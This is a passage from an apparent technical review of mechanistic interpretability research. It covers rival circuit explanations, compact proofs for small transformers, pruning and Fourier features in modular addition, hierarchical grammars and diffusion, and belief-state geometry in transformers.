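Even a perfect score does not show that a description is the only correct one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for "1 then 0" and "0 then 1".

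Researchers usually interpret a network by starting either from the network itself or from a guess about its algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits (subsets of the neurons and connections) that compute XOR perfectly with everything else removed. On average, each circuit could be read as a sequence of logic gates in 536 different ways. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps under every interchange intervention. Both algorithms fit perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

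The median number of explanations rose steeply with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, it went from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline leveled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

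Unlike a coarse and a fine account of the same process, these explanations conflict, because they disagree about which steps the network takes or where it takes them. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments. The circuit test is fairly weak because it only compares outputs on ordinary inputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria from causal abstraction could rule out some explanations, for instance by requiring an interpreter to account for the parts left out of a circuit.

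Someone who only wants to predict or control a behavior can use any description that makes that reliably possible, even if rival descriptions remain. But finding out whether a model reaches its answers by a particular line of reasoning requires ruling out those rivals.

### What an unrestricted translation allows

The problem becomes worse if interpreters may use any translation they like. In a trained network, a variable such as B₁ seldom has its own neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that no grouping of neurons revealed the matching algorithm in a network trained on the task, but rotating a layer's activity did, because each new axis was a mixture of neurons (though researchers dispute what some interventions on such mixtures show). Once interpreters may rotate the activity, they need a reason not to use more complicated translations too.

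Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that shows what can go wrong. One of its parts, D₁, records whether the first pair matches, but no other part uses this information. Another part, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part compares the two objects in the second pair, but an interpreter can still get the right value for B₂ every time by defining it as "match" whenever D₁ and D₂ agree.

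Interventions work too, if the interpreter may rewire the circuit to carry them out. To set B₁ to "no match", the interpreter has to replace D₂ with a new part that depends only on the second pair. The circuit then meets the definition of implementing the matching algorithm, even though the intervention supplied the comparison that the circuit lacked.

In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that this problem is general. As Geiger, Harding and Icard summarize the theorem, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it if translations are unrestricted. The network must be large enough to hold the algorithm, and its layers must be roughly one-to-one, so that different patterns of activity stay different. The translations that make this possible tend to be complex and contrived.

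The natural reply is to restrict the translations, but it is hard to justify a particular restriction. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a contrived translation shows implementation in a minimal sense but deny that it necessarily explains much. A good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. A child who uses the simple algorithm to solve the matching task with shapes and faces should also be able to solve it with arrows after learning to tell up from down. A translation that follows how the system really works can extend to the arrows, but a contrived one probably won't.

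Interpreters can therefore check a translation by fitting it on one kind of input and testing it on another. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues that used only linear translations, such as rotations. The variables found this way helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices that used a different currency. Linear translations may still be too restrictive in some cases, since small recurrent networks can store sequences in a nonlinear form. But Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly.

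### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If many descriptions fit one network, it may be easier to determine whether two networks work the same way than to describe how they work. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't contribute to the behavior, then check whether a network's representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if its own variants are always closer and 1 if they are closer only half the time, in which case the comparison does not distinguish the two networks.

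Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. Each network checked whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The method therefore detected similarity at two scales, the exact algorithm and the general approach.

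Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the same recipient-naming test that Deshpande used. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this test. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but only 0.13 between them. This suggests that researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one in the same family, at least on a task where they already know which parts to alter. However, two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why.

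Their theory also shows what a coarse interpretation costs. For interpretations A₁ and A₂, they prove a bound of the form

distance between A₁ and A₂ ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + s,

where r is the distance between the two networks' representations and s collects the approximation errors. Each κ is the largest distance between two networks that implement the same interpretation. A coarser interpretation has more implementations and therefore tends to have a larger κ, so similar representations provide less evidence that two coarse interpretations are equivalent. Allowing every possible translation makes κ as large as it can be.

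### Separation of scales and four ways it can fail

Separation of scales, the limit that Greenspan and colleagues want on the influence of discarded detail, has a simple mathematical form. Let c be the coarse part that the interpreter keeps, let f and f′ be two possible settings of the discarded detail, and let O be the observable. The requirement is that

|O(c, f) − O(c, f′)| ≤ ε

for every f and f′ in the allowed range, with ε no larger than the error budget. They note that this resembles causal abstraction, but they also want a scale, a path from one level of description to the next, and numerical limits on when the guarantee holds.

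The matching network satisfies the inequality for some ranges of input. The coarse part is whether each pair has a gap, and the discarded detail is its size. If every gap is either zero or between m and 199m, for some positive m, then changing a gap's size within that range never changes the output, so ε is zero. A few lines of algebra prove this. With the star, the gaps range from 1 to 201, so the guarantee fails.

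When discarding detail changes an observable too much, Greenspan and colleagues suggest several possible causes. The description may order details along the wrong scale, for instance by strength of activity when the network organizes them by the length of text they span. The order may be right but the cutoff may be in the wrong place. The measure of relevance may also not suit the computation. For example, a ranking based on how well features predict a text's topic would put exact digits near the bottom, even though arithmetic depends on them.

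The remaining possibility is a "dangerously irrelevant" feature, which still matters after it has shrunk. The term comes from the physics of renormalization. In a simple model of a magnet, the magnetization m settles at 1/√(2u), the value that minimizes −m² + um⁴. In some versions of the model, u shrinks with each step of coarse-graining, but it can't be set to zero because the expression would then have no minimum. Instead, m grows as u shrinks, from about 7 when u is 0.01 to about 71 when u is 0.0001.

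A similar error can occur with the matching network, although nothing in it shrinks step by step. Its output depends on the small difference between the weights of 1 and 0.99. Rounding 0.99 to 1 changes y to |p − q| − (p + q), which is −2 times the smaller gap. This is never positive, so the simplified network outputs "yes" for every input. A test that used only inputs whose correct answer is "yes" would miss the failure. Greenspan and colleagues conclude that researchers must choose observables carefully enough to catch such features.

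Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous separation of scales in toy models and under restricted conditions. In larger networks, researchers can disturb the discarded directions and measure how much the observable changes, but these experiments can miss the disturbance that would change it most. Greenspan and colleagues consider a weaker, probabilistic guarantee more achievable than a strict bound on every discarded component.

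### Proofs about small transformers

Researchers have proved guarantees of this general kind for very small transformers, the type of network used in most language models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with one attention head, a component that gives each number a weight and passes on a weighted mixture of information about them. The models' average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

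Gross and colleagues found that all the models work the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight. The head then copies the number it attends to.

They turned this interpretation into proofs. Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that the model's accuracy is at least that number. For any part of the model the interpretation does not explain, the proof assumes the values that would reduce accuracy most. A good interpretation leaves less to assume and lets the program skip most of the work of checking inputs. A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

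| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat parts of the model separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Running the model on all 16.8 million inputs gives its exact accuracy but uses almost no understanding of how it works. The second strategy uses the finding that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It checks only inputs containing the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the model gets all the relevant simple cases right, the proof shows it also gets the full input right. This takes about four million times fewer operations and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs cut the number of operations by another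 factor of 16, but their guarantees are much weaker.

The last row shows how treating parts separately can weaken a proof. Suppose one part contributes z to a score and another contributes −z, where z can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always zero, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately uses z = 0 for the first and z = 10 for the second, which gives a lower bound of −10. The correction groups the terms that depend only on the shared variable, so that z has the same value in all of them.

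More faithful interpretations also tend to give stronger guarantees. Some of the shorter proofs assume that a single pattern explains how the head assigns its weights. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was usually stronger for models where that pattern was more dominant. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations from any source on accuracy and simplicity. It names two papers that use this approach, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

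The main obstacle to a proof is the small errors that an interpretation leaves over. The dominant attention pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next one, so keeping only this pattern gives a very accurate approximation. But the pattern comes from multiplying four matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

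The proven bound on a coarse description's error can be far larger than the actual error. Suppose the description leaves out 10,000 terms, each +0.01 or −0.01 at random. Most of them cancel, so their total is typically about 1 in size, but it would be 100 if they all had the same sign. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it can show that the terms cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, a better interpretation would not always lead to a better proof.

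They suggest that researchers might settle for guarantees about how errors typically combine, which would be much tighter. The drawback is that the matching network with its occasional stars could satisfy a guarantee about typical cases, since it is right on 99.8 percent of ordinary inputs.

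## What pruning small networks shows about compression and meaning

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero. A researcher can prune weights in a chosen order and measure what the network can still do after each step, which shows how much detail it can lose. If the network has learned a well-understood task, the researcher can also check whether it contains the expected features. These two measurements don't always agree, because a network that still works after heavy pruning may be harder to describe than one that doesn't.

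### Pruning by Fisher information

Berman and colleagues tested their Fisher cutoff on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow layer. An encoder reduced each 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit from 784 pixel values to 20 numbers, and a decoder rebuilt the image from them. The encoder had 15,680 weights, one for each pairing of a pixel with one of the 20 numbers. After training, the researchers deleted the encoder weights below the cutoff, left the decoder alone and measured how well the network still reproduced the images.

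The Fisher values averaged 0.71, with a large gap near 0.1. Deleting the weights below the gap hardly changed the error, and the network still worked well after losing more than half of its encoder weights. Deleting weights above the gap raised the error noticeably. The gap's position depends on how much error the probability model assumes, but the gap would be there in any units.

Up to the gap, deleting the weights with the lowest Fisher values first did less damage than deleting weights at random or deleting the smallest first. Soon after the gap, deleting the smallest first did better. Berman and colleagues consider this unsurprising because the Fisher method is by then deleting weights that matter, but a good ranking should still do the least damage for the same number of deleted weights. The Fisher values separated useless weights from useful ones but did not put the useful ones in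 the best order. One likely reason is that they measure the effect of a small change to a single weight, while pruning makes large changes to many.

The gap may have a mundane explanation. Pixels near the edge of a digit image are nearly always black, and a weight has no effect when its pixel is black, so its Fisher value is close to zero. Training also hardly changes such a weight, so it probably keeps its random starting value. That value may be large, in which case ranking weights by size would not identify it as unimportant. If this is right, many of the weights the cutoff identified were those for the blank margins of the images. Berman and colleagues did not examine what the 20 numbers stood for, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the cutoff also matched a level of detail in the network's features.

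### How a network can add with waves

To compare compression with features, researchers need a task whose features they know in advance. A popular choice is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 20 = 7. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores each of the 113 possible answers.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down a complete set of weights that solves this task with one layer of hidden neurons. Each neuron has a frequency k, which turns a number n into the angle 2πkn/p, where p is the number of hours. The neuron adds two waves and squares the result:

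[cos(2πka/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkb/p + φ₂)]²,

where φ₁ and φ₂ are random shifts. Squaring multiplies the two cosines together. Since 2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B), one of the resulting terms depends on the sum of the two numbers:

cos(2πk(a + b)/p + φ₁ + φ₂).

The neuron's output weight for a possible answer q is cos(2πkq/p + φ₁ + φ₂). Multiplying the two and applying the same rule gives

½cos(2πk(a + b − q)/p),

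plus a term that still has a random shift. If q is the right answer, the cosine in this expression is 1 at every frequency, so the contributions of all the neurons add up. The terms with random shifts mostly cancel when there are enough neurons. For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, and the 56 cosines add up to 56 for the right answer and −½ for each wrong one.

Gromov trained networks on the task and found that they learned approximately this solution. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time, also use only a few frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that the existence of a solution does not explain why training finds it, and traces the choice of frequencies to statistics of the training data.

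Gromov also introduced a score for how cleanly a neuron uses a single frequency. It breaks the neuron's weights into sine and cosine waves with strengths w₁, w₂ and so on, and computes

Σwᵢ⁴ / (Σwᵢ²)².

The score is 1/n if the neuron uses n waves equally, so it is 1 for a single wave and ½ for an equal mix of the sine and cosine of one frequency. With p = 113, random weights would score about 0.03 or less.

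### Grokking and steady learning

Modular addition is the standard task for studying grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns to handle new ones. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that groks ends up different from one that learns steadily. They produced both kinds of learning with the same network and data by scaling the random starting weights, since large starting weights favor memorizing. They counted a run as grokking if the network took more than twice as long to reach its best accuracy on test data as on training data, give or take 5 percent.

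The network for modular addition had 512 hidden neurons and learned from 70 percent of all pairs of numbers up to 112. A smaller network was trained to classify 16 by 16 images from a simulated magnet. Each pixel is a "spin" with a value of +1 (up) or −1 (down). In the magnet's ordered phase, neighboring spins tend to agree, while in its disordered phase they point in random directions.

Two quantities help to tell the phases apart. The magnetization is the sum of all the spins. The energy is minus the sum of the products of neighboring spins, so it is low when neighbors agree. If opposite edges of the image count as neighbors, the values for three simple images are:

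| Image | Magnetization | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| All spins up | 256 | −512 |
| Top half up, bottom half down | 0 | −448 |
| Random spins | about 0 | about 0 |

A network that used only magnetization would confuse the second image with the third. Manning-Coe and colleagues included ordered images with low magnetization in the training data to make the network more likely to use energy.

The researchers conclude that grokking and steady learning produce the same features. In the spin task, the activity of nearly every neuron in the final layer rose or fell almost exactly in line with the energy, although some neurons in three of the grokked runs followed the magnetization instead. In modular addition, most neurons used the sine and cosine of one frequency. The average Fourier score was 0.43 for grokked networks and 0.53 for steadily trained ones.

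In modular addition, the Fourier score kept rising before the sudden improvement, while test accuracy was still flat, so the network was developing its features before they improved its answers. In the spin task, by contrast, the neurons' match with the energy did not improve until test accuracy did.

### The same features can take more or fewer weights

To measure compressibility, Manning-Coe and colleagues deleted the smallest weights in each layer, a growing fraction at a time, and plotted test accuracy against the fraction deleted. If A is the area under this curve, the compressibility is

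c = 1/(1 − A).

For example, if accuracy stays at 100 percent until three-quarters of the weights are pruned and then drops to zero, A is 0.75 and c is 4. The network could perform equally well with a quarter of its weights.

On modular addition, the grokked networks were all about equally compressible, whatever the size of their starting weights. The steady networks became more compressible as their starting weights got smaller. In this "compressive regime", training error rose in proportion to the gain in compressibility, but test error was unrelated to compressibility. Two networks can therefore learn the same features and perform the task equally well, yet need very different numbers of weights.

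This result depends on the details of training. The compressive regime disappeared when the network processed 200 examples between weight updates instead of 64, and it never appeared in the spin task. We therefore can't conclude that steady learning generally produces more compressible networks than grokking.

The most striking compression came from raising the weight decay, which continually shrinks weights toward zero during training. With ten times the usual weight decay and small starting weights, Manning-Coe and colleagues could delete 95 percent of the weights with a 5 percent drop in accuracy. The paper's abstract reports this as 25-fold compression, five times that achieved in grokking. In the body of the paper, however, the factor of five compares this result with the highest compression among networks trained with the usual weight decay. The most compressible of those networks had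 learned steadily, so the factor does not measure the difference between steady learning and grokking.

The figure of 25 seems to come from the area formula, since keeping 5 percent of the weights makes a network only 20 times smaller. In another comparison, which kept the stronger weight decay fixed, networks with starting weights twice as large needed 32 percent of their weights to stay 95 percent accurate, about six times as many. In a conference talk about the same work, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton said that grokked and steady networks differed in efficiency by up to an order of magnitude.

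### A smaller network can be harder to describe

In the most compressed networks, the average Fourier score fell by almost a factor of ten. It started at about 0.5, so it would have ended at 0.05 or slightly above, near the 0.03 expected of random weights. These networks could still add, but most of their neurons no longer had the single-frequency pattern that makes other networks for this task easy to understand.

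This was an extreme case, and Manning-Coe and colleagues note that the networks were close to failing. When they raised the weight decay by another 30 percent, the networks learned nothing. But the more compressible networks also had lower Fourier scores under the usual weight decay, though the pattern was milder.

A similar pattern appeared during training. Compressibility peaked soon after the network mastered the task, at 67 percent above its final level in grokked networks and 50 percent above it in steady ones. It then fell, making the network harder to prune, while the Fourier score kept rising and the neurons became easier to describe. The temporary peak appeared in every run on modular addition, including those without a compressive regime.

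Pruning a network can make it harder to describe. A wave over 113 numbers takes 113 weights, nearly all of them needed to give it its shape, but a person can describe it with a frequency, a strength and a shift. If pruning leaves only six of those weights, the network is smaller, but describing them as waves now takes nearly every frequency. Gromov's solution also becomes more accurate with more neurons, because the unwanted terms cancel better, while the formula that describes it stays the same length. Interpretability depends on whether the weights follow a pattern that people can recognize, not on how many of them the network can do without. Gross and colleagues relied on patterns of this kind to write compact proofs for small transformers.

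The low average score might exaggerate the loss of structure, though, because it counts every neuron equally, however small its weights. Suppose strong weight decay had shut down 95 percent of the neurons, leaving them with tiny random weights that score 0.03, while the other 5 percent produced the network's output and still scored 0.5. The average would be about 0.05, but the working part of the network would be as easy to describe as before. Alternatively, each neuron might combine several frequencies, which the right mixtures of neurons might still reveal. Manning-Coe and colleagues suggest checking whether superposition is greater in the compressive regime. A score weighted by each neuron's contribution to the output would help distinguish these cases.

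Weight decay can also make features clearer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes grokking as a three-stage process in which weight decay removes stray frequencies and leaves a clean Fourier solution. Weight decay can therefore help or hinder interpretation, probably depending on its strength.

### Weak support for a Fisher limit

Greenspan and colleagues cite these experiments to support their conjecture that Fisher information limits how finely anyone can interpret a network. They suggest that the compressive regime suppresses directions that carry little information, while grokking does not. The results can be read this way, but Manning-Coe and colleagues obtained their main results by ranking weights by size, and pruning worked less well when they ranked weights by Fisher value instead.

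They found this puzzling because the Fisher values were much more unequal than the sizes of the weights, which should have made unimportant weights easier to identify. They also estimated the networks' degeneracy, which is roughly how freely the weights can change without affecting the error. A more degenerate network should in theory be more compressible, but they found no relationship between degeneracy and compressibility.

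A bigger problem for the conjecture is that this study didn't test an interpretation at several cutoffs. The Fourier scores describe the networks before pruning. A direct test would compress one network step by step and use the Fourier formula to predict its answers at each step, including its mistakes after someone manually changes the strength of one frequency. The conjecture would gain support if the predictions began to fail just where the Fisher information became too low to distinguish neighboring settings of a feature.

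### Merging neurons instead of deleting weights

Pruning removes details one at a time, but physicists often coarse-grain a system by merging neighbors. Neurons have no natural neighbors, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, defined neighbors for them. They trained 30 networks of Gromov's design to add on a clock with 97 hours. For each pair of neurons, they calculated how much changing the size of one neuron's weights alters the error's sensitivity to the size of the other's. They then arranged the neurons in a line so that those strongly linked by this measure were close together. The links between the closest pairs were 2.1 times as strong as those between the most distant pairs, whereas a random arrangement showed no such pattern.

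Next, they merged each pair of adjacent neurons, turning 500 neurons into 250 blocks. Before and after merging, they measured the average strength of the links between immediate neighbors and between next-nearest neighbors. They estimated that, around the moment of grokking, merging multiplies small differences in these averages by 1.57 along one direction and 1.62 along another. In renormalization theory, these factors predict five exponents, which describe how quantities such as the variation between training runs change near the transition. Direct measurements of the exponents differed from the predictions by 1 to 10 percent.

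This is the closest any of these experiments comes to renormalization as physicists practice it, but the agreement rests on little data. Chen and colleagues used 65 combinations of training time and weight decay, but weighted those near the transition so heavily that, by a standard formula, all 65 count for about as much as two equally weighted ones. They also used a different range of training times for each of the three exponents they measured over the course of training.

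The result is also little help in deciding which details to leave out, because Chen and colleagues found two relevant directions, which grow with each step, and no irrelevant ones. Their merged description consists only of weight sizes and links between blocks. It can't add two numbers, so we can't use it to check whether merging neurons preserves the network's answers or the frequencies that produce them.

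## Experiments on data whose hierarchy is known

Modular addition has known features, but they have no levels. Natural language has levels such as words, phrases and topics, but nobody has a complete list of them, so nobody can check whether a description of a language model includes the right ones. The usual scores are a poor substitute for this check. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. If researchers generate data from a hierarchy they specify, they can check whether a description is right at each level.

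### A grammar with known levels

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, generate data with the random hierarchy model, an artificial grammar with L levels of rules and v symbols at each level. Each symbol can expand in m different ways, each time into s symbols of the level below. The rules are random, except that no two symbols can share an expansion. The lowest-level string therefore determines every symbol above it.

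Here is a grammar with L = 2, s = 2, v = 3 and m = 2.

| Top symbol | Expansions | Middle symbol | Expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | AB or CA | A | ab or cc |
| Y | BC or AA | B | ba or bc |
| Z | CB or BA | C | ac or ca |

To produce a string, we choose a top symbol, say X, and one of its expansions, say AB. We then expand A into cc and B into ba, which gives ccba. Only 24 of the 81 possible four-letter strings can occur under these rules. Anyone who knows the rules can work backwards, since cc comes only from A, ba only from B, and AB only from X.

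The string can be described correctly at three scales: ccba, AB and X. Changing cc to ab alters the letters but neither of the coarser descriptions, because cc and ab are both expansions of A. Changing cc to ca turns A into C and X into Z. A layer that represents only the middle scale should therefore respond when cc becomes ca but not when cc becomes ab.

The middle level also helps with prediction. Suppose a network receives cca and has to predict the last letter. The second pair starts with a, so it could be ab, from A, or ac, from C. But cc is an A, and no rule puts C after A, so the last letter must be b. The same reasoning works for aba, since ab is also an A. A network that treats cc and ab the same has to learn this only once.

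### The amount of data limits the depth

A network can discover that cc and ab belong together because they have the same correlations with the letters that follow. Correlations are weaker between letters that are farther apart in the tree, and a finite training set blurs them with sampling noise. Let k be the level of the lowest symbol from which two letters both descend, and let f = m/vˢ⁻¹, which is the share of possible expansions that the rules use. Cagnetta and Wyart show that the typical correlation is about

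√[(1 − f) / (v³m²ᵏ⁻¹)],

while the noise in P training examples is about 1/√(v²P). The two are equal when

P = vm²ᵏ⁻¹ / (1 − f).

Each extra level therefore requires m² times as much data. With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, a network needs about 340 examples for level 1, 22,000 for level 2 and 1.4 million for level 3. Memorizing the strings would require far more examples, since a three-level grammar can produce 67 million different strings. When Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on this grammar, the prediction error fell in steps, at roughly the predicted training set sizes.

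They then checked whether the activity inside convolutional networks followed the hierarchy. The layers of these networks combine neighboring inputs and can be built to match the grammar's tree. The grammar had four levels, 16 symbols and 4 expansions per symbol. They either swapped a symbol's expansion for another expansion of the same symbol, such as cc for ab, or replaced the symbol with a different one, which changed cc to ca. Once the training set passed the predicted size for a level, layers above that level stopped responding to a change of expansion but still responded to a change of symbol. The predicted sizes were about 1,400 examples for level 2 and 22,000 for level 3.

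For this kind of data, researchers can calculate how much of the hierarchy a network has learned, which nobody can yet do for a language model. A network trained on too little data learns the fine levels but not the most abstract ones. This limit is at the opposite end of the hierarchy from the implicit cutoff that Greenspan and colleagues describe, which is the finest level a network resolves. If a network has learned from 10,000 examples, an explanation that uses level-3 symbols describes the data's grammar rather than what the network has learned.

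The limit resembles Bayesian renormalization in one respect, since more data make finer differences in probability detectable. But it comes from noise in the training set rather than from the Fisher information of the trained network's features, so it does not test Greenspan and colleagues' conjecture.

Cagnetta and Wyart looked for the same limit in Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles. In the Shakespeare text, the correlation between two characters falls with their distance t roughly as 1/t¹·⁴. If noise hides weak correlations as it does in the grammar, the data needed to use a context of length t should grow as t²·⁸, so doubling the context would take about seven times as much data. They trained transformers on contexts of different lengths, and each stopped improving at about the training set size this predicts. The result supports the link between the amount of data and the length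 of context a network can use, but it does not show that the networks learned any particular grammatical category.

### Noise can change the class and spare the parts

Researchers also use diffusion models to look for levels, by adding a chosen amount of noise to an image, having the model remove it, and comparing the result with the original. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) works out what the best possible denoiser would do with strings from the random hierarchy model.

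Such a denoiser first infers the hidden symbols, working up from the noisy letters. Let p be the probability it assigns to the correct symbol at one level. Averaged over the random rules, the probability one level up is about

p′ = [pˢ + fc(1 − pˢ)] / [pˢ + f(1 − pˢ)], where c = (m − 1)/(mv − 1).

With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, the outcome depends on whether p starts above or below 0.29.

| Levels up | Starting at 40% | Starting at 20% |
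|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 13% |
| 5 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 99% | 3% |

A random guess among 32 symbols would be right 3 percent of the time. Above the threshold, neighboring symbols correct one another's errors because the rules allow so few combinations. This works only if s times f is less than 1 (here it is 0.5). Otherwise, even slight noise grows from level to level until all information about the top symbol, which corresponds to an image's class, is lost.

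The lowest levels have no such threshold, and the chance of recovering them falls smoothly as noise increases. Different classes also share parts, so a part can be recovered even when the class is not. In the small grammar, ccba belongs to X and caba to Z, but both end in the same B.

Sclocchi and colleagues tested the prediction on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They compared 10,000 originals with their regenerated versions by running both through an image classifier, whose early layers respond to local details and whose last layer gives the class. Similarity in the last layer dropped sharply about halfway through the noising process. Similarity in the early layers fell smoothly, and past the halfway point it was the highest of any layer. In one case, a dog turned into a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears.

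An image can lose its class while keeping some of its small parts, so the amount of noise is not a simple cutoff between coarse and fine features. These results contradict an earlier study's conclusion that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features.

When a symbol high in the tree changes, many of the letters below it change together as a block. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) predicted that these blocks would be largest at the noise level where the class is lost. They measured block size by summing the correlations between changes at every pair of positions and dividing by the sum of each position's correlation with itself. The result is 1 if every position changes independently, and 4 if positions always change in separate blocks of four.

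For text, a diffusion language model filled in hidden tokens (words or pieces of words) in Wikipedia passages. The blocks were largest when about 60 percent of the tokens were hidden, and changes were then correlated over 7 or 8 tokens. For ImageNet, the peak came 60 to 70 percent of the way through the noising process, around the point where the class changed.

Long-range correlations alone do not produce such a peak. When Sclocchi and colleagues ran the same analysis on random patterns with long-range correlations but no hidden hierarchy, the blocks kept growing until the noise was complete. The peak is good evidence that text and images have some hierarchical structure, but it does not identify the levels. Seven or eight tokens is about the length of a phrase, much shorter than a passage on one topic.

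### Beliefs that form a fractal

The symbols in a grammar are either present or absent, but a good predictor also needs to represent uncertainty. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on the output of hidden Markov models. These are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token with each move. The best possible predictor keeps track of a "belief state", which is a list η of the probabilities of the hidden states. When token x arrives, the new belief state is

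η′ = ηTₓ / (the sum of the entries of ηTₓ),

where Tₓ is a table of the probabilities that the process, starting in each state, emits x and moves to each other state.

One of their examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 0 1 knows that the random bit is next. An observer who sees 1 0 knows only that the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. Both observers should give the next token a 50 percent chance of being 0. But if it is 0, the first should then expect another 0 and the second a 1.

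A description that groups activity by the next token it predicts would merge these two belief states, so it could not explain why their predictions differ one step later. In Rosas and colleagues' terms, such a description is not closed, because the detail it leaves out affects its later states.

Transformers do represent such belief states separately. Shai and colleagues trained one on a process in which every third bit is 1 if exactly one of the previous two was 1. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the belief states accounted for 95 percent of the variation in distances between the corresponding patterns of activity, while differences in next-token predictions accounted for only 31 percent. The whole arrangement appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers, so an interpreter who studied one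 layer at a time would have missed it.

Another process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. Together, the belief states form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at every magnification. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer to the belief states, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the map to 20 percent of the data and applied it to the rest, but not when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

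An interpreter might summarize the triangle as three clusters, one for each corner. This would preserve which hidden state is most likely but not how likely it is. A belief state of 98, 1 and 1 percent would fall into the same cluster as one of 40, 30 and 30 percent, although their predictions of what happens next can differ by 58 percentage points.

Smaller clusters would lose less, and we can calculate an upper limit on the loss. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that the probability of any future sequence is a linear function of the belief state. If δ is the sum of the absolute differences between two belief states over all the hidden states, their probabilities for any future event differ by at most δ/2. If δ never exceeds 0.02 within a cluster, those probabilities stay within one percentage point of each other. For an ideal predictor, this is the separation of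 scales that Greenspan and colleagues want, even though the fractal has no natural finest level. The limit isn't guaranteed to hold for the transformer, whose later layers might respond strongly to a small difference.

Shai and colleagues used processes with no more than five hidden states. They expect belief states for natural language to need more dimensions than a transformer has, so the network would have to compress them. One way is to represent independent parts of the world separately. A belief state about five independent processes with three states each takes 242 numbers if it covers every combination, but 10 if it covers each process separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* studies this kind of compression. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this work to two agents that respond to each other, and finds that transformers represent each agent's belief state separately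 and causally rely on these representations. Shai and colleagues had not tested whether transformers causally rely on the belief states they represent.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) studies how the network computes the pattern. It attributes the different patterns in intermediate layers to the limited kind of updating that attention can perform. It also reports that recurrent networks have the same final pattern, so the final pattern does not depend on attention.

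### Testing sparse autoencoders against the answer key

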